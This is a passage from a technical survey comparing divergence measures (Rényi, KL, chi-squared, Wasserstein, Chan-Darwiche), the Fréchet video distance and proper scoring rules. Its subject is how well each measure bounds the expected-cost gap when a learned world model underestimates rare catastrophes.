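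KL and chi-squared both belong to the Rényi family. For an order α above 0 other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

Van Erven and Harremoës show how Rényi divergence relates to the other measures. It equals KL(P ‖ Q) in the limit as the order approaches 1, ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and the log of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x) at infinite order. At order ½, it is a function of the squared Hellinger distance. The divergence never decreases as the order rises.

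The test sequence separates these orders clearly:

| Cost n | KL(P ‖ Q) | KL(Q ‖ P) | χ²(P ‖ Q) | Largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.00082 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000013 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |

As n grows, both directions of KL divergence tend to 0, while chi-squared divergence equals (n − 1)/(n + 1) and tends to 1. For Rényi divergence of order α, the catastrophe contributes n^(α−2) to the sum in the definition. The divergence therefore tends to 0 for every order below 2, tends to ln 2 at order 2, and grows without limit at higher orders.

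The switch happens at order 2 only because the modelled probability in this sequence is the square of the true one. If the catastrophe instead has true probability 2/n and modelled probability 1/n, the error is milder but the expected-cost gap is again 1. Chi-squared is then 1/(n − 1), which tends to zero as n grows, as does the Rényi divergence of every finite order. The largest log ratio stays at ln 2. A Rényi divergence of high finite order is therefore good at detecting a model that is wildly wrong about a catastrophe's probability, but not one that is wrong by a factor of two, even when the stakes are enormous.

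### Bounding the probability of a rare event

Often a designer wants to know how likely a particular event A could be in reality, given its probability in the model. Order 2 gives a simple answer. Write each P(x) in A as P(x)/√Q(x) times √Q(x), and apply Cauchy-Schwarz:

P(A)² ≤ ( Σ over A of P(x)²/Q(x) ) × Q(A) ≤ (1 + χ²) × Q(A)

P(A) ≤ √( (1 + χ²) × Q(A) )

For the shortcut, this bound is the square root of 1.0998 × 0.0000001, or about 0.00033, so the true expected cost is at most 332. The true probability is 0.0001, so the bound is about three times too high. The second-order bound from the Hellinger distance allowed a gap of about 900.

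The version for any order α above 1 comes up often in research on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a published result. *Differential privacy from axioms* (2025) lists it among the basic facts about Rényi divergence:

P(A) ≤ ( exp(D_α(P ‖ Q)) × Q(A) )^((α−1)/α)

The exponent is ½ at order 2 and approaches 1 as the order rises, so the bound comes closer to being proportional to the modelled probability. At order 1 the exponent is zero and the inequality says nothing. The results for the shortcut are:

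| Order | Divergence in nats | Highest true probability allowed | Highest expected cost allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.006 | 0.0047 | 4,650 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.00033 | 332 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.0001003 | 100.3 |
| Infinite | 6.91 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Anantharam (2017), in *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences*, proves a formula that helps to explain the jump between orders 2 and 3. For α above 1,

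D_α(P ‖ Q) = max over R of { KL(R ‖ Q) − α/(α − 1) × KL(R ‖ P) }

The maximum is reached at a third distribution R that would be very surprising if the model were right but less surprising in reality. If R makes a catastrophe certain, its KL divergence is 16.1 nats from the model and 9.2 nats from reality. At order 3, subtracting 1.5 times the second figure from the first leaves 2.3 nats, which is nearly the whole Rényi divergence. At order 2, subtracting twice the second figure gives a negative result, so the maximum must come from a distribution in which a catastrophe is far from certain.

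### Why KL can fail where Rényi divergence works

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) begins its argument for the higher orders by calling the Donsker-Varadhan formula "not useful" for problems with rare events. That formula was exact on the shortcut, where the higher orders of Rényi divergence only came close, but the shortcut is unusual. Its model is wrong only about the catastrophe, so the entire divergence comes from that event. Most of a real model's divergence comes from small errors about ordinary outcomes, and the KL figure doesn't show how much comes from the catastrophe. The Donsker-Varadhan bound therefore has to cover the case where all of it does. The true probability can then be as high as roughly the KL divergence divided by the log of the ratio of the true probability to the modelled one. This limit barely changes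 if the modelled probability is made a million times smaller.

An example from Atar and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The model is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, over one unit of time. In reality the walk also has a slight upward drift of 0.1. The event is the path rising above a given level at some point. They use level 4, and the same formulas give the figures for level 8. KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.005 nats in both cases.

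| Level | Modelled probability | True probability | Allowed by KL | Allowed by the best Rényi order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.76 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.84 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At level 4 the KL bound is about 20 times too high. At level 8 it is more than 70 billion times too high, while the Rényi bound is within 3% of the true value. The best Rényi orders are about 44 for level 4 and 83 for level 8. The log-ratio distance is useless here because it is infinite: the ratio between the two distributions grows without limit as the path's endpoint rises. Paths that end very high are so improbable, however, that the Rényi divergence is finite at every finite order.

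Their general result replaces both sides of the Donsker-Varadhan bound with exponential averages. For α above 1 and any function g of the outcome,

1/(α − 1) × ln E_P[ exp((α − 1) g) ] ≤ (1/α) × ln E_Q[ exp(α g) ] + D_α(P ‖ Q)/α

(Their definition of the divergence includes the factor 1/α, so their version omits it.) Setting g to zero on the event and to minus infinity elsewhere turns this into the bound on P(A). Both sides are now on a logarithmic scale, which suits a probability that shrinks exponentially. Suppose that over n independent steps the modelled probability of some event falls like exp(−cn), and the model's error adds d nats of KL per step. The KL bound then levels off at around d/c as n grows, but the Rényi bound keeps falling exponentially if the divergence per step is small enough.

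Dupuis and colleagues optimise this bound over all orders and find that it gives no information once KL(P ‖ Q) exceeds ln(1/Q(A)). For an event with a modelled probability of 1 in 10 million, that limit is 16.1 nats, so a long simulation with small errors at every step can eventually reach it.

The higher orders also limit how heavy the tails can be. Blanchet and Murthy show that if the model's tail falls like x^(−k), then any distribution at a finite Rényi divergence of order α from it has a tail that falls at least about as fast as x^(−k(α−1)/α). For k = 3 and α = 2, this bound is x^(−1.5), which falls slowly but still gives a finite expected loss. They suggest using a lower order the less one trusts the model's tail. This is a sensible way to use expert judgement, but the data can't settle the choice, because it concerns outcomes more extreme than any observed.

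### Log-ratio distance and the Chan-Darwiche distance

The log-ratio distance is the largest log ratio in either direction over all outcomes:

L(P, Q) = max over x of | ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) |

On the shortcut, the log-ratio distance L is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If every cost is zero or more, the true expected cost is at most exp(L) times the modelled expected cost, which here gives a bound of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Unlike the bounds for total variation, this one needs no separate constant for the stakes. A log-ratio distance of 0.01 guarantees that the modelled expected cost is within about 1% of the true one, whether the catastrophe costs a thousand or a trillion.

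Dupuis and colleagues nevertheless call the bound at infinite order "much cruder" than their own. The infinite-order bound is exact on the shortcut because the catastrophe is the outcome with the largest ratio. If the model also underestimates the probability of a harmless rare event, such as an unusual cloud, by a factor of a million, the log-ratio distance doubles to 13.8. The bound on the probability of a catastrophe then rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, although the true probability is unchanged.

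Ratios are most useful when an agent receives new evidence. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) studies Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution out of tables of conditional probabilities. In one example, people are reported to be leaving a building but there is no smoke, and the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises the network's answer to 0.65, so an absolute change of 0.016 becomes one of 0.15. In another case, an infinitesimal change in a table moves a conditional probability by 0.5. The change in the odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, stays bounded. In the alarm example, the odds of tampering rise by a little under a factor of two both before and after the evidence.

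The distance that bears their names measures this. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, define it as

D_CD(P, Q) = ln max over x of P(x)/Q(x) − ln min over x of P(x)/Q(x)

For any event A and evidence B, the odds of A given B under P are within a factor of exp(D_CD) of the odds under Q. For the shortcut, the largest ratio is 1,000 and the smallest is just under 1, so the distance is again about 6.9.

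Suppose a warning light always comes on before a catastrophe, and also comes on by mistake in 1 of every 100,000 safe trips. Once it is on, the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.91, and the model's is 0.01. The total variation between model and reality rises from 0.0001 before the warning to 0.9 after it. The odds differ by a factor of 1,000 in both cases, which is within the bound given by the Chan-Darwiche distance. This error doesn't always change the decision. If a catastrophe loses 1,000,000, even a 1% chance of one is reason enough to turn back when turning back loses less than 10,000. But if turning back loses 100,000, an agent using the model would continue when it should turn back.

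They use the distance to repair a network while disturbing its other conclusions as little as possible. To lower one probability of tampering from 2.87% to 2.5%, their software could change a single entry in the alarm's table, at a distance of 0.995 from the original network, or adjust the whole table, at a distance of 0.445. Another conclusion with a probability of 10% could end up anywhere from 3.9% to 23% after the first repair, and from 6.6% to 15% after the second.

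Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2012) report in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* that both KL and the Chan-Darwiche distance are intractable to compute in general for Bayesian networks. The largest ratio is also hard to estimate for a world model. A sample of outcomes can be used to estimate average log loss, but it may not include the outcome with the largest ratio.

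### Errors over many steps

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) states that when steps are independent, their Rényi divergences add up at every order from 1 to infinity. At infinite order, the divergence is the log of the largest ratio, so adding divergences multiplies the largest ratios. Two trips along the shortcut therefore have a largest ratio of a million, which occurs when both end in catastrophe. That case hardly affects the probability of at least one catastrophe, which is still about 1,000 times higher in reality than in the model. But the log-ratio distance applies the largest ratio to every event, so its upper bound on that probability is 0.2, while the true value is 0.0002.

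For repeated independent trips, the bounds on the probability of at least one catastrophe are:

| Trips | True probability | Allowed by KL | Allowed by order 2 | Allowed by log-ratio distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00033 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1 |

KL now gives the best bound, and it was exact on one trip, because the model has no other errors for the bound to cover. A high order works well for one step with an extreme ratio, but its bound loosens faster as steps accumulate. At 100 trips, an order of about 1.7 would give a bound of 0.018, far lower than order 2 gives. No single order suits every problem, so it helps to compute the bound at several orders and keep the lowest.

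When the ratio is close to 1 at every step, an intermediate order does much better than multiplying the worst cases. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) considers n steps, each of which may depend on the ones before, as in a simulated rollout. If the log ratio at each step is at most ε in either direction, then for a sufficiently rare event

P(A) ≤ exp( 2ε √( n ln(1/Q(A)) ) ) × Q(A)

The exponent in this formula grows with the square root of n, whereas multiplying the ratios for each step gives an exponent of nε. If there are 1,000 steps, with an error of about 3% in every probability at each step, and the model gives an event a probability of 1 in 10 million, multiplying the ratios allows the true probability to be 10¹³ times higher. That bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing. This formula limits the factor to about 2,000, so the true probability is at most 0.0002. The assumption is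 demanding, though, because the 3% has to hold for the rarest outcome of each step as well as for the common ones, and on the shortcut the error is a factor of 1,000.

### Outcomes the model leaves out

An outcome outside the model's support makes KL(P ‖ Q), chi-squared, every Rényi divergence of order 1 or more and both log-ratio distances infinite, whether that outcome is a catastrophe or an unusual cloud. An infinite value therefore shows that the model is missing an outcome, but not whether that outcome matters.

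A common remedy is to give every listed outcome a minimum probability, or floor. A floor of 1 in a million for the shortcut's catastrophe reduces the log-ratio distance to 4.6 and adds about 1 to the modelled expected cost, so the agent still takes the shortcut. A floor of 1 in 100,000 raises the modelled cost to the break-even point, but it would do the same for every road with that floor, including perfectly safe ones. This remedy also doesn't help with outcomes that nobody has listed.

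The difference between a tiny probability and zero hardly matters on a single trip, as the shortcut showed, but it does matter over an unlimited period. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves that in games of chance that go on forever, the probability of winning changes continuously with the transition probabilities as long as the same transitions remain possible. He also proves that this continuity can fail when the set of possible transitions changes, even in a simple Markov chain with no players. An agent that takes the shortcut forever is certain to meet a catastrophe eventually, after 10,000 trips on average. The model with a probability of 1 in 10 million also predicts that a catastrophe is certain, but after 10 million trips on average, while a model with a probability of zero predicts that it will never happen.

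## Wasserstein distance

The measures described so far compare the probabilities of outcomes and ignore how different the outcomes are. If a model predicts that a parcel will land 1 cm from where it actually lands, its total variation from reality is 1 and its KL divergence is infinite, exactly as if it had predicted a landing 100 km away. The Wasserstein distance tells these two errors apart. If we think of the model's probability as a pile of sand, the distance is the least average distance that the sand has to travel to take the shape of reality:

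W(P, Q) = min E[ d(X, Y) ]

Here X is an outcome drawn from P, Y is an outcome drawn from Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The user chooses the *ground distance* d(x, y) between two outcomes.

The Wasserstein distance W defined earlier can also be written in its dual form, as the largest difference between the averages under P and Q of any function f with Lipschitz constant 1. For any pairing, the difference between the two averages is the average of f(X) − f(Y), which can't be more than the average of d(X, Y). The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem shows that the best f reaches the minimum average distance over all pairings. By the dual-class rule, a cost function with Lipschitz constant K has an expected-cost gap of at most K × W.

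### Choosing the ground distance

On the shortcut, the model and reality disagree only about where 0.0000999 of the probability belongs, so W is 0.0000999 times the ground distance between a catastrophe and a safe arrival. That distance could be almost anything:

| How outcomes are compared | Catastrophe to safety | Wasserstein distance | Lipschitz constant of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes 1 apart | 1 | 0.0000999 | 1,000,000 |
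| Position in metres, catastrophe 1 cm from safety | 0.01 | 0.000000999 | 100,000,000 |
| Difference in cost | 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 1 |

The distance in the first row is total variation. In every row, the last two columns multiply to 99.9, the true expected-cost gap. The stakes have to appear in either the distance or the constant, so if an evaluation reports only the distance, the stakes are visible only in the last row.

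Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual argument for preferring this distance. Suppose each action moves the agent left or right at random by c₁, and the model predicts moves of c₂ instead. Total variation can be 1 and KL infinite however close c₁ and c₂ are, whereas W is |c₁ − c₂|. They also ran 100,000 trials with small random environments and random models of them. A model's Wasserstein error was a good guide to its error in value when a state's reward was its position in a list, so that neighbouring states had similar values, but it was no better a guide than total variation or KL when the rewards were random. A catastrophe right beside ordinary outcomes resembles the random case, because neighbouring states then have very different values.

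### How errors grow over many steps

To bound the error over a whole rollout, Asadi and his co-authors treat a random transition as a random choice among deterministic functions, such as "move up" and "move left" on a grid. Let K be the largest distance that any of these functions can put between two states that start 1 apart. If K differs between reality and the model, the smaller value can be used. Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein distance between the model and reality at any state and action.

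At each step, the dynamics stretch the error already present by a factor of up to K, and the model adds a new error of up to Δ. After n steps the distance is therefore at most

Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With a one-step error of 1 cm and 100 steps, this is below 10 cm if K = 0.9, 1 m if K = 1, and nearly 1.4 km if K = 1.1. Passing two distributions through the same dynamics never increases the total variation distance between them. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) points out that the same may not hold for the Wasserstein distance.

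If the single-step cost has Lipschitz constant K_c, adding up the discounted errors gives a bound on the error in value:

| V(s) − V̂(s) | ≤ γ × K_c × Δ / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γK) )

The sum converges only if γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, K has to be below about 1.01, so the dynamics can increase the distance between states by at most about 1% per step. Asadi and colleagues calculate that K is 2 even for a simple grid, because a wall can stop an agent in one cell but not in the next. The bound then applies only if γ is below one half.

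Unlike the simulation lemma, the bound allows unbounded costs, because it depends on how steeply the cost changes between neighbouring states rather than on the maximum cost. It is exact when the dynamics are deterministic and linear and the cost is linear. For a cost that rises steadily by 1 per metre, with K = 1, γ = 0.99 and a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound on the value error is 99.

It also suggests that developers should keep the Lipschitz constant of a learned model low. Asadi and his co-authors did this by limiting the weights of neural networks on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. An intermediate limit produced the best policies. Too strict a limit probably stops a model from reproducing abrupt changes, such as a fall from a ledge.

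*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) shows that under similar conditions the value function is Lipschitz, with constant K_c/(1 − γK). Minimising W is therefore equivalent to minimising a "value-aware" loss, which measures a model's errors by their effect on values. Substituting the Lipschitz constant into the telescoping lemma from *MOPO* gives the same bound.

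### The 2026 bound for training in imagination

Timor and colleagues extend the bound to agents that train in imagination, with a learned cost and a policy that reacts to the state. For deterministic dynamics, where the Wasserstein distance between two predictions is just the distance between two points, the expected-cost gap is at most

ε_cost / (1 − γ) + γ × L_c × (1 + L_π) × ε_dyn / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ × L_f × (1 + L_π)) )

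Here ε_cost and ε_dyn are the largest errors in the predicted cost and the predicted next state, and L_c, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the cost, the dynamics and the policy. The policy matters because a small error in the predicted state may change the agent's action, which adds to the error.

This makes the condition stricter, since γ × L_f × (1 + L_π) now has to be below 1. If γ = 0.99 and the dynamics preserve differences between states (L_f = 1), then L_π has to be below about 0.01, so the policy would barely react to where the agent is. Timor and his co-authors leave open what happens when the condition fails.

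The formula also uses worst-case errors over all states and actions, which nobody can measure directly for a large network. To study how errors shrink with more data, the paper used the average squared error on held-out transitions as a stand-in. In its synthetic environment, the reward error fell almost in inverse proportion to the amount of data, but the dynamics error fell only in inverse proportion to the 0.11th power of that amount, so halving the dynamics error would take roughly 500 times as much data.

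### The cliff case

Suppose a model predicts that a robot walking towards a ledge will stop half a centimetre before the edge. The robot instead stops half a centimetre beyond the edge and falls, which carries a penalty of 1,000,000. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual stopping positions is 0.01 metres, but the error in the predicted penalty is 1,000,000.

For K × W to cover this error, K would have to be at least 100 million per metre. If the model were wrong by only a millimetre, but still on the wrong side of the edge, K would have to be a billion. No finite constant is enough, because the cost jumps at the edge. This failure is worse than the one on the test sequence, where the stakes had to keep rising. At a cliff, the Wasserstein distance can go to zero while the gap stays at 1,000,000, even though the cost is bounded and never changes.

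Total variation equals 1 for the robot's error, but it would also equal 1 if the robot stopped a centimetre from the predicted point in the middle of a wide floor.

Cliffs of this kind are common in control problems. Fan and Ramadge argue that value functions are generally unlikely to be Lipschitz, because a small push at the boundary between stability and instability can change the rest of the trajectory. Their example is a robot that falls when its leg is nudged and incurs penalties for a long time afterwards. They add that the Lipschitz constant can be very large even where the assumption holds.

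If the robot's stopping point is random, the expected cost becomes a smooth function of the average stopping point, but the bound is still far too loose. Suppose the stopping point follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.68 cm, and the robot stops on average about 2.5 cm before the edge in reality and 3.5 cm before it in the model. The true probability of a fall is then about 1 in 10,000 and the modelled probability about 1 in 10 million, so a one-centimetre error reproduces the shortcut example. The expected cost changes fastest when the average stopping point is at the edge, at a rate of 59 million per metre. The bound on the expected-cost gap is therefore about 590,000, while the true gap is still 99.9.

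Using the slope where the robot stops, instead of the steepest slope anywhere, would lower the bound to about 590. Timor and his co-authors found a similar difference when they used their theory to predict the best split between dynamics data and reward data. Their predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 2,000 on standard control problems when they used Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere, but were close on their nonlinear test cases when they used the sensitivities of the actual value function. However, measuring the local slope at a ledge requires knowing that the ledge exists.

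A designer could instead set the ground distance between a fallen robot and a standing one to 1,000,000. The cost function is then no longer steep, but the dynamics are, because two stopping points a centimetre apart lead to outcomes 1,000,000 apart. Timor and colleagues recommend learning a representation of the state that keeps all the Lipschitz constants low. At a cliff, such a representation would have to put the two stopping points far apart as well. This would solve the problem, because the model's one-centimetre error would then count as a large one, but such a representation can be learned only from data in which something falls.

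### Higher orders and ψ-weak topologies

The distance defined above has order 1. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the pth power of the distance moved, and then takes the pth root:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min E[ d(X, Y)^p ] )^(1/p)

Higher orders give more weight to long moves. When outcomes are compared by cost, the order-2 distance on the shortcut is about 10,000, while the order-1 distance is 99.9. On the test sequence, the order-2 distance grows roughly as the square root of n, although the expected-cost gap never exceeds 1. The order-2 distance depends on differences in the spread of costs as well as in their average.

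Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, put these distances in a more general framework. They start from the weak topology, the most common definition of convergence for distributions, which requires only that the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit distribution. They warn that two distributions can be close in this topology and have completely different tails, and that the financial crisis showed how badly this can lead people to underestimate risk.

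A ψ-weak topology repairs this with a weight function ψ that grows with the size of the outcome. One way to measure closeness in it is

d_ψ(P, Q) = d_weak(P, Q) + | E_P[ψ] − E_Q[ψ] |

where d_weak is a standard distance for the weak topology (the Prohorov metric). If the first term is small, the two distributions agree about ordinary outcomes, so a large second term has to come from the tails. On the test sequence, the first term tends to zero. With ψ equal to the cost, the second term is exactly the expected-cost gap, 1 − 1/n. With ψ equal to the squared cost, it is n − 1. Choosing the pth power of the cost gives the same notion of convergence as the Wasserstein distance of order p.

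The choice of ψ determines which summaries of risk a close model gets right. Krätschmer and his co-authors consider convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost. (Convex means, roughly, that spreading a stake over several risks never makes the total riskier.) They prove that all such measures that are finite for the relevant class of costs are continuous in the ψ-weak topology exactly when doubling a large cost multiplies its weight by at most some fixed factor. Powers pass this test and exponentials fail it. For some common measures the results are:

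| Measure of risk | Wasserstein order that makes it continuous |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 |
| CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases | 1 |
| Expected cost plus a penalty on the pth moment of above-average costs | p |
| Variance | 2 |
| Entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(β × cost)] | None |

A small Wasserstein distance of any finite order does not guarantee a small error in entropic risk. Suppose that β = 1 and that a catastrophe of cost n occurs with probability exp(−n), while in the model the cost is always 0. At n = 50, the order-2 distance between reality and the model is less than a billionth, and the distance of every finite order tends to zero as n grows. The entropic risk stays at about 0.69 in reality and is 0 in the model, because entropic risk weights the catastrophe by exp(n), which exactly cancels its probability of exp(−n).

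Continuity guarantees agreement in the limit but doesn't show how fast the error shrinks. When outcomes are compared by cost, W is the average difference between the two distributions' costs at matching ranks, so the error in CVaR is at most W/α. If α is 1 in 10,000, CVaR on the shortcut is 1,000,000 in reality and 1,000 in the model. W is 99.9, so the difference of 999,000 equals the bound.

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, compare several risk measures used in finance and report that expected cost and CVaR are continuous in the order-1 distance. Their summary table lists the variance as continuous too, but the modelled half of the test sequence is a counterexample. As n grows, a cost of n with probability 1/n² approaches zero cost in the order-1 distance, while its variance tends to 1.

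They also discuss value at risk, the level that costs exceed only in some fixed fraction of cases. Value at risk is usually continuous even in the weak topology, which some statisticians consider an advantage. On the test sequence, however, it is robust because the catastrophe does not affect it once n is above 100, when the 1-in-100 value at risk is zero in both reality and the model. Krätschmer and colleagues therefore reject a simple division into robust and non-robust measures, and grade each measure by the lowest order that makes it continuous.

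### The Fréchet video distance

Developers of world models that generate video often grade them with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which *World Models* lists among the common metrics. Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, introduced it. An evaluator runs a set of real clips and a set of generated clips through I3D, a neural network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, and records a list of numerical features for each clip. The evaluator then fits a Gaussian (a multivariate normal distribution) to each set of features, with means μ_R and μ_G and covariance matrices Σ_R and Σ_G, and calculates

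FVD = | μ_R − μ_G |² + Tr( Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½ )

This is the square of the order-2 Wasserstein distance between the two fitted Gaussians, as Lee and Kim (2026) also state in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*. This is easy to check with a single feature, where shifting and stretching one normal distribution turns it into the other with the smallest possible mean squared displacement. That displacement is (μ_R − μ_G)² + (σ_R − σ_G)², and the formula reduces to the same expression. The Gaussian assumption is made for convenience. Unterthiner et al. say that a Gaussian is seldom an accurate description of the data but is a reasonable approximation in a suitable feature space, and *Beyond FVD* (2024) describes the distance as intractable without that assumption.

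A rare clip can affect FVD only through the means and covariances. Suppose that 1 clip in 10,000 shows a crash, and that crashes lie 10 standard deviations from the average along one feature, whose standard deviation is 1. If a model never generates a crash, its mean is off by 0.001 and its standard deviation by 0.005, which adds less than 0.00003 to its FVD. *WorldLens* (2025) reports scores between 58 and 222 for six driving models. The crash's contribution to FVD shrinks with the square of its frequency, whereas the squared distance between the actual distributions, without the Gaussian fit, would shrink only roughly in proportion to the frequency.

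Part of this problem comes from the features FVD uses rather than its formula. If the only feature were the cost of the outcome, the shortcut would have an FVD of about 94 million. But FVD's ground distance is measured between features trained to recognise human actions, and nothing in that training puts a crash far from a near miss. A crash and a near miss also differ mostly in motion, and according to Lee and Kim, FVD favours the appearance of individual frames over motion, so a flickering clip can still score well.

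The evaluation clips may not include a crash. *Orbis* (2025) calculates FVD from 800 clips on one driving dataset and 400 on another, and *MAD* (2026) uses 5,000 generated clips. An event that occurs in 1 in 10,000 clips has about an 8% chance of appearing among 800 clips and a 39% chance among 5,000. Unterthiner and his co-authors found that even two sets of real clips from the same dataset typically have an FVD above zero because of sampling error, which could easily hide the small contribution of such a rare event. Evaluators also usually make the generated car follow the real car's path, as *ReactDrive* (2026) describes, and drivers mostly take paths that end safely, so the score provides little information about what the model would predict for a dangerous action.

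*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows that FVD can miss large differences in how often models generate collisions. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents and had models continue each one from half a second before the collision. Two leading driving models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. In the other scenes, the car often slowed or stopped although the model had been told to follow the recorded path, or the gap to the other vehicle never closed, and in one scene a van vanished. A model that the researchers had trained on both routine driving and accident videos generated a collision in 86% of the scenes, yet its FVD on routine clips was comparable to or better than the scores of the other two.

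The difference also affected decisions. The researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy and used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Before the dummy began to cross, the predictions of the model trained on accidents led to braking too early at 10% of the decision points. Once it had begun to cross, that model's predictions led to braking at every point, compared with 30% of the points for Vista's.

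## Forecast scores and how learned weather and video models handle extremes

The distances described so far compare a model with the true distribution, which nobody can observe directly. An evaluator usually has only a series of forecasts and the outcome that followed each one. A *scoring rule* assigns each forecast a penalty based on the outcome, and the evaluator compares models by their average penalties. Weather researchers rely heavily on such scores, and their studies supply most of the evidence on how learned models handle extremes.

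### Proper scoring rules

Let S(Q, x) be the penalty for forecasting the distribution Q when the outcome is x. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, give the standard definitions. A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the true distribution P, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than P itself. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The excess penalty for forecasting Q when P is true is

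d(P, Q) = E_P[ S(Q, x) ] − E_P[ S(P, x) ]

It is never negative, so every proper score defines a divergence between truth and forecast. For log loss, the divergence is KL(P ‖ Q).

Two other scores are common. The Brier score for a single event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. If the event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the excess penalty is (q − p)². The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to a numerical outcome, such as a cost or a temperature. Write F_Q(z) for the probability that Q gives to values up to z. Then

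CRPS(Q, x) = ∫ ( F_Q(z) − 1[x ≤ z] )² dz

where 1[x ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. This is a Brier score for every possible threshold, added up. Its excess penalty is the integral of (F_Q − F_P)². The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of cost is the same integral with the absolute difference in place of the square, and for rare events the square makes a great difference. On the shortcut, the Wasserstein distance is 99.9 and the excess CRPS is 0.01.

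| Score | Expected penalty, perfect forecast | Expected penalty, the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.00102 | 0.00161 | 58% |
| Brier score | 0.00009999 | 0.00010000 | 0.01% |
| CRPS | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.01% |

On the test sequence, all three divergences tend to zero as n grows. CRPS takes some account of the stakes because it is measured in units of cost, but the excess CRPS is only (1/n)(1 − 1/n)², which tends to zero. An evaluator using CRPS would therefore see almost no difference between a perfect model and one that understates the danger a thousandfold.

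The choice between strictly proper scores matters when data is limited. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model it would hardly matter, because all of these scores favour the true distribution. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned two models for tabular data on several scores in turn and found that the choice changed their performance. Training on CRPS does very little to correct an error like the one on the shortcut.

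### The Brehmer-Strokorb theorem

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this insensitivity. A forecast's expected score can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution's even when the two have different kinds of tail, meaning that the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding a cost x does not converge to a finite positive number as x grows.

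Their argument mixes two distributions. Let P be the truth and R any distribution with a heavier tail, and let the forecast be

M = (1 − λ) P + λ R

for some small λ. Imagine for a moment that outcomes really came from M. Because the score is proper, forecasting M would then do at least as well on average as forecasting P. A share λ of these outcomes comes from R, and on that share M can beat P by at most d(R, P), since no forecast does better there than R. On the remaining share, which comes from P, M can lose no more than it gained. Hence

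d(P, M) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × d(R, P)

The right-hand side goes to zero as λ does, but however small λ is, the costs far enough out in M's tail come almost entirely from R.

For example, suppose that the cost is exponential with mean 1 under P, that it exceeds x with probability 1/x² under R for every x above 1, and that λ = 0.01. The excess CRPS of M is then about 0.00003, compared with an expected score of 0.5 for the true distribution. The probability of a cost above 20 is 2 in a billion under P and 25,000 in a billion under M.

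Here the forecast has the heavy tail and reality has the light one, which is safer than the reverse. The same steps show that if M is reality and P is the model, the excess penalty is at most λ × d(R, P). The earlier heavy-tailed example against KL divergence was such a mixture, with λ = 1/10,000 and d(R, P) of about 37 nats. The bound requires d(R, P) to be finite, so it doesn't cover log loss when the model gives zero probability to an event that can happen. The expected penalty is then infinite, but the evaluator finds this out only if the event happens.

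Asking forecasters for a single number about the tail works no better. Brehmer and Strokorb consider quantities whose value for a mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values, such as the worst possible cost and the usual index of how heavy a tail is. They prove that no scoring function rewards an honest report of such a quantity. They also prove that, under mild conditions, adding questions about any finite number of quantities that can be scored this way does not help.

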